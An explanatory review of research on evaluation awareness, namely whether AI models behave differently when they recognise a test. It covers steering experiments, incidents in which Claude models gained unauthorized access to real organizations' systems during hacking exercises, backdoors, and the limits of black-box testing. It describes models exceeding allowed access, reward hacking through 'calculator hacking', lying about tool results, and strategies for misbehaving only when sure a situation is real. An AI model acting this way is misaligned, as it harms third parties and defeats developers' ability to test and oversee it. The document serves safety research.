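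If models always behaved better in tests, a developer could at least treat a test result as a lower limit on misbehavior in use. They don't. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several open models toward or away from test awareness by adding or subtracting a direction in their activations. They then measured how many harmful tasks the models carried out:

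| Model | Without steering | Steered toward test awareness | Steered away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |

Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when it was less aware of being tested, so an ordinary test would make it look safer than it is. QwQ and Distill-Qwen carried out fewer. When more aware of a test, they may have treated the task as an exercise in which they should do what the examiner asked. Consistent with this, all three models carried out more of the tasks when the scenario was hypothetical rather than realistic, and QwQ carried out 69.7% of them even without steering.

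A model's behavior seems to depend a great deal on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) distinguished remarks in Qwen3-32B's reasoning that the user was testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user was testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts called FORTRESS, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability than after remarks about boundaries. To check whether the remarks influenced compliance, the researchers inserted them at the start of reasoning that had contained none. Ten of the 11 inserted remarks shifted compliance in the expected direction.

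This result makes the suppression experiments harder to interpret. If a developer halves the rate at which a model mentions tests, but most of the remarks that disappear were about tests of ability, the model may still be behaving well because it believes someone is checking its limits.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also improve its score. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior. The bias fell sharply for almost every model. This fits the pattern for remarks about boundaries, because the added sentence said outright that behavior was being examined.

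Researchers have also tried to remove models' awareness of being tested by rewriting the prompts. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* used a probe to score how realistic each of 371 role-playing prompts seemed, then rewrote the prompts to resemble real use without changing the task. After rewriting, honesty rose by 12.63%, deception fell by 25.49% and refusals rose by 12.82%. In another published version of the paper, these changes are about half as large, at 5.26%, 12.40% and 6.38%. Both versions report changes in the same direction, so the direction of the effect is less uncertain than its size.

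In both versions, models looked more deceptive on test-like prompts than on realistic ones. This is evidence against the opening claim that benchmarks overestimate how trustworthy models are. A model may treat lying as acceptable when it interprets a role-play as a game. The realistic prompts also led to more refusals, which may explain some of the drop in deception, because a model that refuses to play the role has fewer chances to deceive.

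These experiments suggest that awareness of being tested tends to improve a model's score when the model believes someone is checking its values or limits, and to worsen it when the model believes it should demonstrate an ability or that nothing real is at stake. Two models can interpret the same prompt in these different ways, so a developer can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin.

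### Making tests more realistic

Anthropic has tried to remove cues that reveal a test from its automated audits, in which one model plays the user and supplies the tool results for the model under test. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that flags anything implausible for the auditing model to rewrite before the tested model sees it. Staff also revised the scenarios by hand, for example by adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced spoken awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the revised scenarios alone.

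Rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models tested, but this does not show that awareness mattered little. Anthropic had removed only awareness that models express, and it had no firm evidence about awareness they don't express. The revisions also moved the temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane material. Some models missed them, which is probably why several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. These missed temptations could have reduced misbehavior enough to hide a rise caused by lower awareness.

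Testers can't remove some cues without removing the test. To find out whether a model would misuse secret information, a tester has to give it some, and that may look odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models, so testers' own system prompts may cause some of the awareness they measure.

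Models also learn about tests from their training data. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists reducing this exposure to information about tests among the main remedies. Donnelly and colleagues mention evidence that models may behave more safely in evaluations when they know how evaluations work, without mentioning it.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

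A model can also make the reverse error and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the exercises had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the others.

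Anthropic first said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It based this on repeated statements to that effect in the models' reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

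The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times, or about 1% of the time. It usually called what it saw part of the simulation, or didn't address whether it was real.

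Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to a harmful plan, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from going ahead, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

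In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. In another, an unreleased research model stopped when it realized its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model continued in most of the replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Reckless behavior in a test therefore matters even if the model knew nothing was at stake, because the same model might also say nothing is at stake when something is. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything and released models have extra safeguards. But Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted misbehavior this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise with some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

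Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the test is a poor way to find out what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

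### Is what models say a good measure?

Most published rates of evaluation awareness count how often models mention being tested in their reasoning. There are good reasons to doubt that these mentions track what drives the models' behavior. A model can be influenced by awareness it never expresses, or mention a test without that affecting what it does.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that models can behave differently in tests without mentioning the test in their reasoning. The researchers trained these models to use a particular coding style more often in tests than in real use, then regenerated the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The gap in coding style between tests and real use was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to behave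 this way, the result shows that such behavior is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common in released models.

In ordinary models, stated awareness of being tested seems to have little relation to the internal signal. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no awareness of being tested. The correlation between stated awareness and the probe's reading of the same prompt never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe. The models may recognize tests without mentioning it in their responses, or the probe may measure something other than recognition.

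What a model says about its situation sometimes has little influence on what it does. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. In a more striking example, new evidence changed what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings but hardly changed what it did. Not all models seem to adapt to being watched, either. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that of 25 models that Sheshadri and others tested in 2025, only five complied at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they believed they were being observed.

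What models say about being tested may become less informative as models change. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw metagaming fall from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time of release, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing its reasons down. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

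Reading a model's activations doesn't yet reliably show whether it recognizes a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to label its own responses by including a section sign (§) whenever it recognized a test, while keeping any mention of the test out of its reasoning. The sign appeared in answers to 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The researchers then applied ten linear probes and two newer kinds of tool for reading activations, without giving them any information about the sign. None could reliably predict which responses would contain it.

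The objection is convincing for rates of spoken awareness, but it doesn't undermine experiments that change awareness and measure what the model then does. Suppose the company's assistant never fails in 10,000 tests, then fails 40 times when the company repeats them with test awareness suppressed. Some of the 40 failures may be side effects of the suppression, but the company now has a reason to distrust its clean result, even if the assistant never mentioned a test. A clean second run would be reassuring only to the extent that the suppression worked.

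## Can outside testing rule out a model that behaves well only in tests?

Suppose the company's assistant never misbehaves in a test but would misbehave in some real conversations. Testers who see only its inputs and outputs (a black-box evaluation) may see no sign of the problem. Several recent papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no feasible amount of black-box testing can rule out this kind of hidden misbehavior. How much this should worry the company depends on whether those assumptions fit its assistant.

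### Two models with identical test results

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a much larger share δ of real ones, and the model's average loss is L higher on triggers than on other inputs. Such a model doesn't have to be deceptive. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that rarely encountered snow in testing and is bought by someone who drives only in a snowy region.

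The proof uses a standard technique called the two-point method, which asks whether a tester could tell two particular models apart:

1. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that respond identically to everything except triggers. In use, their risks differ by δL.
2. Draw m test inputs at random. The chance that none of them is a trigger is (1 − ε)^m, and in that case both models produce the same results.
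3. Let a fair coin decide which model the tester gets. When the results are the same for both, the tester can only guess, so the chance of picking the wrong model is at least (1 − ε)^m / 2.
4. Any estimate of R_dep amounts to such a guess, because it falls closer to one model's true risk than to the other's. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least half the difference, or δL/2.
5. Multiplying these gives an average error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. Since this averages over both models, the expected error for at least one of them must be that large.

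Suppose the company runs 100,000 tests, one test input in a million is a trigger, 5% of real inputs are triggers, and the assistant always fails on them (L = 1). The tests then have a 90.5% chance of containing no trigger. The unavoidable expected error is 0.05/4 × 0.905, or about 0.011. At ten million conversations a day, that is an error of about 113,000 conversations a day. In practice, a company that sees no failures will report a risk near zero, which is right for the safe model but misses 500,000 failures a day for the unsafe one.

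More tests of the same kind help only if some of them include triggers. If one random test in a million includes a trigger, about 3 million tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one, which is feasible. At one in a trillion, the same chance would take about 3 trillion tests. This is the overlap problem again, because reweighting the results can't account for triggers that never appeared in the tests.

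### Testers who choose their own prompts

Human testers rarely sample at random. They pick a prompt, read the response and decide what to try next. For testers like these, Srivastava proves a different lower bound on the error:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0000002, or roughly two conversations a day instead of 113,000.

The bound is so small because the proof places triggers at random among all possible inputs, so that earlier responses give no hint about where the next one lies. Choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help, since each has the same one-in-a-million chance of being a trigger. But real users' inputs also have that chance on average, so the unsafe model would fail only about ten times a day. A tester who missed the problem entirely would be only slightly wrong about how often the model fails.

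Skilled testers would miss a large risk only if real inputs hit triggers far more often than anything the testers would think to try. Snow isn't such a trigger, because a tester who suspects it is a problem can ask for it. The trigger would have to be a signal in real use that testers can't produce.

Srivastava models such a signal with a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x. The people running the deployment hold the key, so they can attach a matching π to every x, which makes δ equal to 1. A tester without the key would have to guess a match, with a chance of one in 2^n for strings of n bits. The tester therefore can't distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one with any feasible amount of testing.

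This result depends more on the secret than on the cryptography. Srivastava points out that the tester must also be unable to compute f, because otherwise they could choose any π and calculate the matching x. Under that restriction, a long random password known to the model and present in every real conversation would have the same effect.

The signal has to be something testers can't produce and the model can check. Ordinary differences between tests and real use seldom meet both conditions. For instance, testers don't know next year's news, but they can make some up, and a model whose training has ended usually can't tell that it's false.

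### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers had already shown that someone who controls training can build in such a signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a backdoor and sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier always approves the loan.

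In the paper's first construction, the firm can add a backdoor to any classifier with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The altered classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Even someone who has seen working triggers can't make a new one, and the backdoor may survive some further training by the bank.

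For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that inspecting the weights also fails to reveal tampering. The firm follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can then tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof covers models built on random features, including networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

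Both constructions need a malicious trainer, so they matter a great deal to a hospital that buys an assistant from a supplier it doesn't trust. A company that trains its own assistant has to worry about them only if an employee or an intruder could have tampered with the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defenses that don't depend on finding the backdoor, such as having the trainer prove that the training ran correctly with properly random numbers. This would show that nobody cheated, but honest training can also produce a model that behaves badly in use.

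### Different policies, same evidence

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops the cryptography and asks what test results could establish about a model's policy, meaning its whole pattern of behavior across all situations. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers observe behavior in only a finite set of situations.
- The model's behavior can depend on cues that are correlated with testing.
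- Some pair of policies agrees in every tested situation and differs elsewhere.

No test of that kind can then distinguish the two policies. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. The theorem also doesn't estimate how likely the bad policy is. But unlike Srivastava's first bound, it doesn't weaken as the test grows, because repeating the same situations adds no information about other situations.

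The same paper describes an invented grid world in which three agents pass every test but behave differently in use. Each agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails line the safe path in all 1,000 test layouts, but in use they are present only half of the time. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. The third aims to save steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails.

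The second agent is fragile and the third is opportunistic, and these faults need different remedies. Neither test results nor a count of failures after release can distinguish the two agents. To find out which one it has, a developer would need to vary the guardrails and the length of the shortcut separately.

Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation. The model's behavior changed when prompts only implied one. So ordinary fine-tuning can produce a policy that depends on an explicit cue, but because the training was deliberate, the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens by accident.

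### How much a test gives away

A second paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), asks how large the difference between test and use can become. A model responds only to what it reads, so if the text carries little information about the setting, its behavior can't depend much on the setting either. Let I be the mutual information between the text and the setting, which measures how much the text reveals on average. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and both settings are equally common, then

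|R_eval − R_dep| ≤ √(2I)

For the bound to hold, the same behavior must also have the same loss in both settings. The paper's definitions allow the loss to differ, but then a gap can arise without any leakage, as with the deleted customer database.

Here the leakage I can range from 0 to 0.69 nats, and the bound is useless from 0.5 up, where it allows a gap of 1. The one-word labels alone from the detector that Williams and colleagues used on conventional tests carry about 0.56 nats. To keep the gap below 3 in 10,000, the leakage must be below 0.000000045 nats. Like the total variation bound, this one helps only when tests and real use are almost indistinguishable.

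Another possible remedy is to block information about the setting inside the model instead of removing it from the text, since only information that reaches the model's decision can influence its behavior. Santos-Grueiro trained models so that a small classifier reading their last layer could no longer tell which setting they were in. The models had three deliberate faults, such as writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. The training could suppress all three without measurable loss of usefulness on the tasks tested.

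The internal results did not always match the models' behavior. Sometimes the insecure code disappeared while the classifier could still identify the setting. In another case, the classifier fell to chance accuracy while a model kept agreeing with flat-earthers. A failed classifier is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost information about the setting. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the training makes such conditional behavior harder to sustain.

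### What an internal probe would need

Srivastava also considers testers who can read a model's internals with a probe that flags triggers. Suppose the probe flags 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs, so its quality γ is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.8. If it flags 14% of real inputs, then δ, the share of those inputs that are triggers, is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8, or 5%. Testers could not learn δ from clean tests, however many they ran.

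According to Srivastava, estimating R_dep to within ε_R, with a chance η of a larger error, takes at most this many samples each from testing and from real use:

(18 / (γ²ε_R²)) · ln(12/η)

For an error of 1 percentage point and η = 5%, that is about 1.5 million samples from each.

This is less helpful than it looks, because the method uses the test samples to estimate how harmful triggers are. If one test input in a million is a trigger, 1.5 million of them would contain one or two triggers, mixed in with about 150,000 false alarms. The proof assumes that every test input gives information about the loss on triggers, so its figure is far too optimistic when triggers are rare in testing.

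The method also needs inputs from real use and a probe whose accuracy is known. If the company could grade the new model's responses to real inputs, grading about 18,400 of them would give the same precision without a probe. A probe is more useful as a warning that triggers exist, if the company can find out what a trigger looks like inside the model.

### A test must be harmless

The theorems don't settle whether real use must contain a signal that tests lack. According to an argument known as the safe-to-dangerous shift, it must for powerful agents. Until developers trust a model, they have to test it where it can't do serious damage, but a useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and so some power to do harm. This difference remains however realistic the test is, and a sufficiently capable model could look for signs of it.

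The argument shows that testing differs from deployment, but the model's input may still be the same in both. If a sandbox and a production server return the same text after a command, the model can't use that text to tell them apart. A chatbot test can be almost identical to real use, because a request for a poison recipe reads the same whether or not the person asking is real. But an agent that works for days with live accounts can examine its surroundings, so a test has to make every website, colleague and bank balance it checks look real. The shift from testing to deployment is therefore a much bigger problem for agents with wide powers than for chatbots.

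The same difficulty affects attempts to measure what a model recognizes. The direct way to check whether the assistant acts differently in real use is to deploy it, but the company doesn't want to do that until it knows the answer. Comparing the model's behavior in a fake test and a fake deployment may not reveal a difference, because the fake deployment is also a harmless test and a capable model might recognize both as tests. Probes and counts of the model's remarks about testing have the same problem, because someone still has to check them against behavior in real use.

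The company might argue instead that its two fakes are easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment. If the model can't tell even the fakes apart, it should also fail at the harder task. But the company could be wrong about which task is harder, since a single overlooked cue could make the real pair easy to tell apart. Testers could also make tests gradually more realistic and note when the model stops recognizing them, but a model that expected this experiment could pretend it no longer recognized them.

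Evidence that a model has been released also accumulates over time, though the first conversation after release may look just like the last test. People write about the model, customers mention its earlier work, and files it edited months ago reappear. A model could wait for such evidence before misbehaving, and a test that perfectly matched the first day of use would not match conditions on the hundredth. Testers can invent a history of use, but a long one has to be consistent with everything else the model can look up.

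### Recognizing real use is enough

Much of the research on this subject concerns evaluation awareness, but a model can defeat a test without ever recognizing one. It only needs deployment awareness, which is the ability to recognize some real situations as real. Consider two badly behaved versions of the company's assistant:

- The first misbehaves unless it recognizes a test. It recognizes 99% of tests, so in 10,000 tests it fails to recognize 100 and misbehaves in them. The company catches it.
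- The second behaves well unless it is sure that a situation is real. It is sure in only 1% of real conversations and never in a test. It passes all 10,000 tests, then has 100,000 opportunities a day to misbehave.

In Srivastava's terms, the second version has an ε of zero and a δ of 1%, so the lower bound on the error stays at 0.0025 no matter how many random tests the company runs. More realistic tests catch the first version, but to catch the second, the company needs tests as convincing as the most clearly real situations in use. Across billions of conversations, some of those situations will be very convincing.

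A model might adopt the second policy by reasoning that it will face tests first and real users later, or it might acquire the policy without this reasoning. If developers retrain a model whenever a test exposes misbehavior, any misbehavior that remains will be the kind that tests don't expose.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests should allow for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They propose using game theory to examine safety cases that rely on tests. As a simple example, suppose a model gains 1 point toward its goals if it gets away with misbehavior and loses 99 if it is caught. Misbehaving is then worthwhile only if the model is more than 99% sure that it won't be caught. The company can make misbehavior less attractive by making real situations harder to recognize,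 or by monitoring real use so that misbehavior has consequences there too.

This example also shows that "test or real use" is a simplification. A model in real use may still be closely monitored, and some tests involve real users. A strategic model's behavior depends on whether misbehavior would have bad consequences for its goals, so ruling out one kind of awareness doesn't rule out every condition it might act on.

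### Would training produce such a model?

Srivastava concedes that the theorems construct worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models resemble them. Training also seems ill suited to producing a cryptographic trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves this for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

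Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the rule was equivalent to a hard problem in cryptography, both stayed at chance level.

This is good evidence that backdoors can in principle be reconstructed, at least when they come from mislabeled data. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as in the bank example. The defender also needs access to the model's weights and a representative sample of triggers. Before release, the company has no such sample, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make one hard to get.

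A model also doesn't need a cryptographic trigger to behave well only in tests. An easily learned cue is enough if the testers don't think of it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys evidence that frontier models already detect tests and behave differently as a result. The reply makes the worst case less plausible, but it still depends on honest training not linking bad behavior to some simple feature of real use.

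### How good the model's recognition has to be

Current models aren't very good at telling tests from real use, but a model that misbehaves only when it is sure it isn't being tested needs to recognize only a few real conversations. The best AUROC that Li and colleagues found was 0.89, well short of perfect, but AUROC measures average performance and can miss this rare ability. Suppose a model recognizes 1% of real conversations with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.505, barely better than guessing, yet it would still have its 100,000 opportunities a day.

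So the company needs to know how often the model is right when it is most confident that a situation is real. Even then, the reply assumes that the model showed its full ability when asked and that the next model won't be much better.

### Setting a limit with human testers

For models at roughly the level of human experts, safety researchers have proposed testing whether people, rather than the model, can recognize real use. Trusted experts explore either a copy of the test or an environment that gives them real power, including live internet access and jobs on a real computing cluster, and try to work out which one they are in. Using trusted people avoids the risk of letting an untrusted model explore a dangerous environment. If the experts can't tell the difference, a model no better than they are at this task probably can't either.

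Models are better than people at some parts of the task, such as inferring a text's source from slight traces of style. The researchers therefore suggest fine-tuning the model itself as a classifier on labeled transcripts of the experts' sessions. This uses the model's skill without letting it act. But a deployed model could also use those traces to decide what to investigate next, and the experts can't imitate that.

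Other differences between people and models make the limit more cautious. The experts notice how long a reply takes and know about events after the model's training ended, so they may spot a fake that would fool the model. The limit then overstates the model's ability to spot fakes, which is the safer error. It would be dangerous to miss a cue that only the model can use, or one that exists in the real deployment but not in the imitation.

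The method also takes a lot of work, and the rule of three applies here too. If experts go through 300 sessions in the real environment and never recognize it with confidence, the upper limit on the share they would recognize is about 1%. At ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 100,000 daily opportunities for a model to misbehave. Lowering the limit to 3 in 10,000 would take about 10,000 sessions with no confident recognition. Classifiers that read only the opening prompt, or transcripts from a weaker model already in use, can reveal obvious flaws with less work, but they don't establish a limit on what a stronger model could discover by exploring.

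Even a successful exercise would cover only the difference between harmless and dangerous settings at release, not evidence that builds up over months of use or random misbehavior too rare for the tests to catch. If a model were far more capable than human experts, their failure to notice a cue would no longer suggest that the model would miss it.

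## How well does replaying real conversations predict a new model's behavior?

A developer with a model already in use can test a new model on recorded conversations instead of invented inputs. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next response. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Because the text comes from real use, it contains few of the cues that let a model recognize an artificial test. Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release, which directly tests the step from R_eval to R_dep.

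### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the new model X and the model already in use Y. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
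4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and measure its rate. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to X's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X responds to conversation prefixes from model Y, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations. For a kind of misbehavior c, they use the simulated rate, r_c(X → Y), to forecast r_c(X), the rate once people are using X.

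The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Each release after GPT-5 could be forecast from earlier conversations, which gave three sets of forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven kinds were disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation, and for misaligned actions it could also read the model's reasoning.

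### When the forecasts were final

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One assumes that each kind of misbehavior stays as common as it was with the previous model. The other relies on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' test results to their rates of that content in real use, then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's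 test result into a forecast.

After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in each baseline and corrected both, which made the simulation look worse by comparison. The table gives p-values, each of which is the probability of the simulation beating the baseline by at least this much if neither method were really better:

| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
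|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either baseline. The p-value for the final comparison with difficult prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, simply describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered.

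### How close the forecasts came

The typical forecast was fairly close across all three releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

The forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any sensible forecast would correlate well with the actual rates, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates that Williams and colleagues published give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, which a developer could have used as a forecast without running the new model.

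The registered tests used a different score. If a forecast gives a misbehavior probability p, and graders flag K of N real responses, its loss is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

Lower is better. When misbehavior is rare, being wrong by a given factor adds to the loss roughly in proportion to the true rate, so the common kinds of misbehavior largely decide the result. These are six of the 20 kinds, with rates per 100,000 responses:

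| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which the previous model's rate could not have done. But its prediction for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and these two results nearly cancel in the total score. Most of the remaining difference between the simulation and the previous model's rates comes from calculator hacking, without which the two would have nearly tied.

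The simulation improved on the previous model's rates mainly where behavior changed. It gave the more accurate prediction for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. When a rate changes little, the previous model's rate is already a close estimate, and any bias in the simulation adds error.

For many release decisions, it is enough to know whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts, pooled across three releases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremist content, the simulation was right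 in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With changes of every size included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The simulation also correctly predicted whether rates would rise or fall 84% of the time across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, again counting only changes of at least a factor of 1.5. However, before release a developer has only the forecasts and doesn't know which rates will actually change that much. It would need to know how often the forecast changes turn out to be real.

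### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a form of deception that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. In GPT-5.1, it was the most common misaligned behavior in the whole study.

OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed set of tests, because nobody had to think of calculator hacking first. The old conversations didn't need to contain it either, since the new model produced it in response to ordinary messages. But this is one example of a fairly common behavior,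 so we can't infer much from it about how well the audit would find rarer ones.

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, so Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This limit assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. At ten million conversations a day, a behavior just below the limit would still occur nearly 300 times a day.

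The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have expected the rate to fall by more than 80%, but it tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also continue its own conversations after release. For each kind of misbehavior,

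forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first ratio, the model and environment stay the same and only the source of the prefixes changes, so it measures the effect of different conversations. In the second, the conversations come from the same source, so a perfect simulation would give a ratio of 1. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, for example if old conversations double the estimate and a poor environment halves it.

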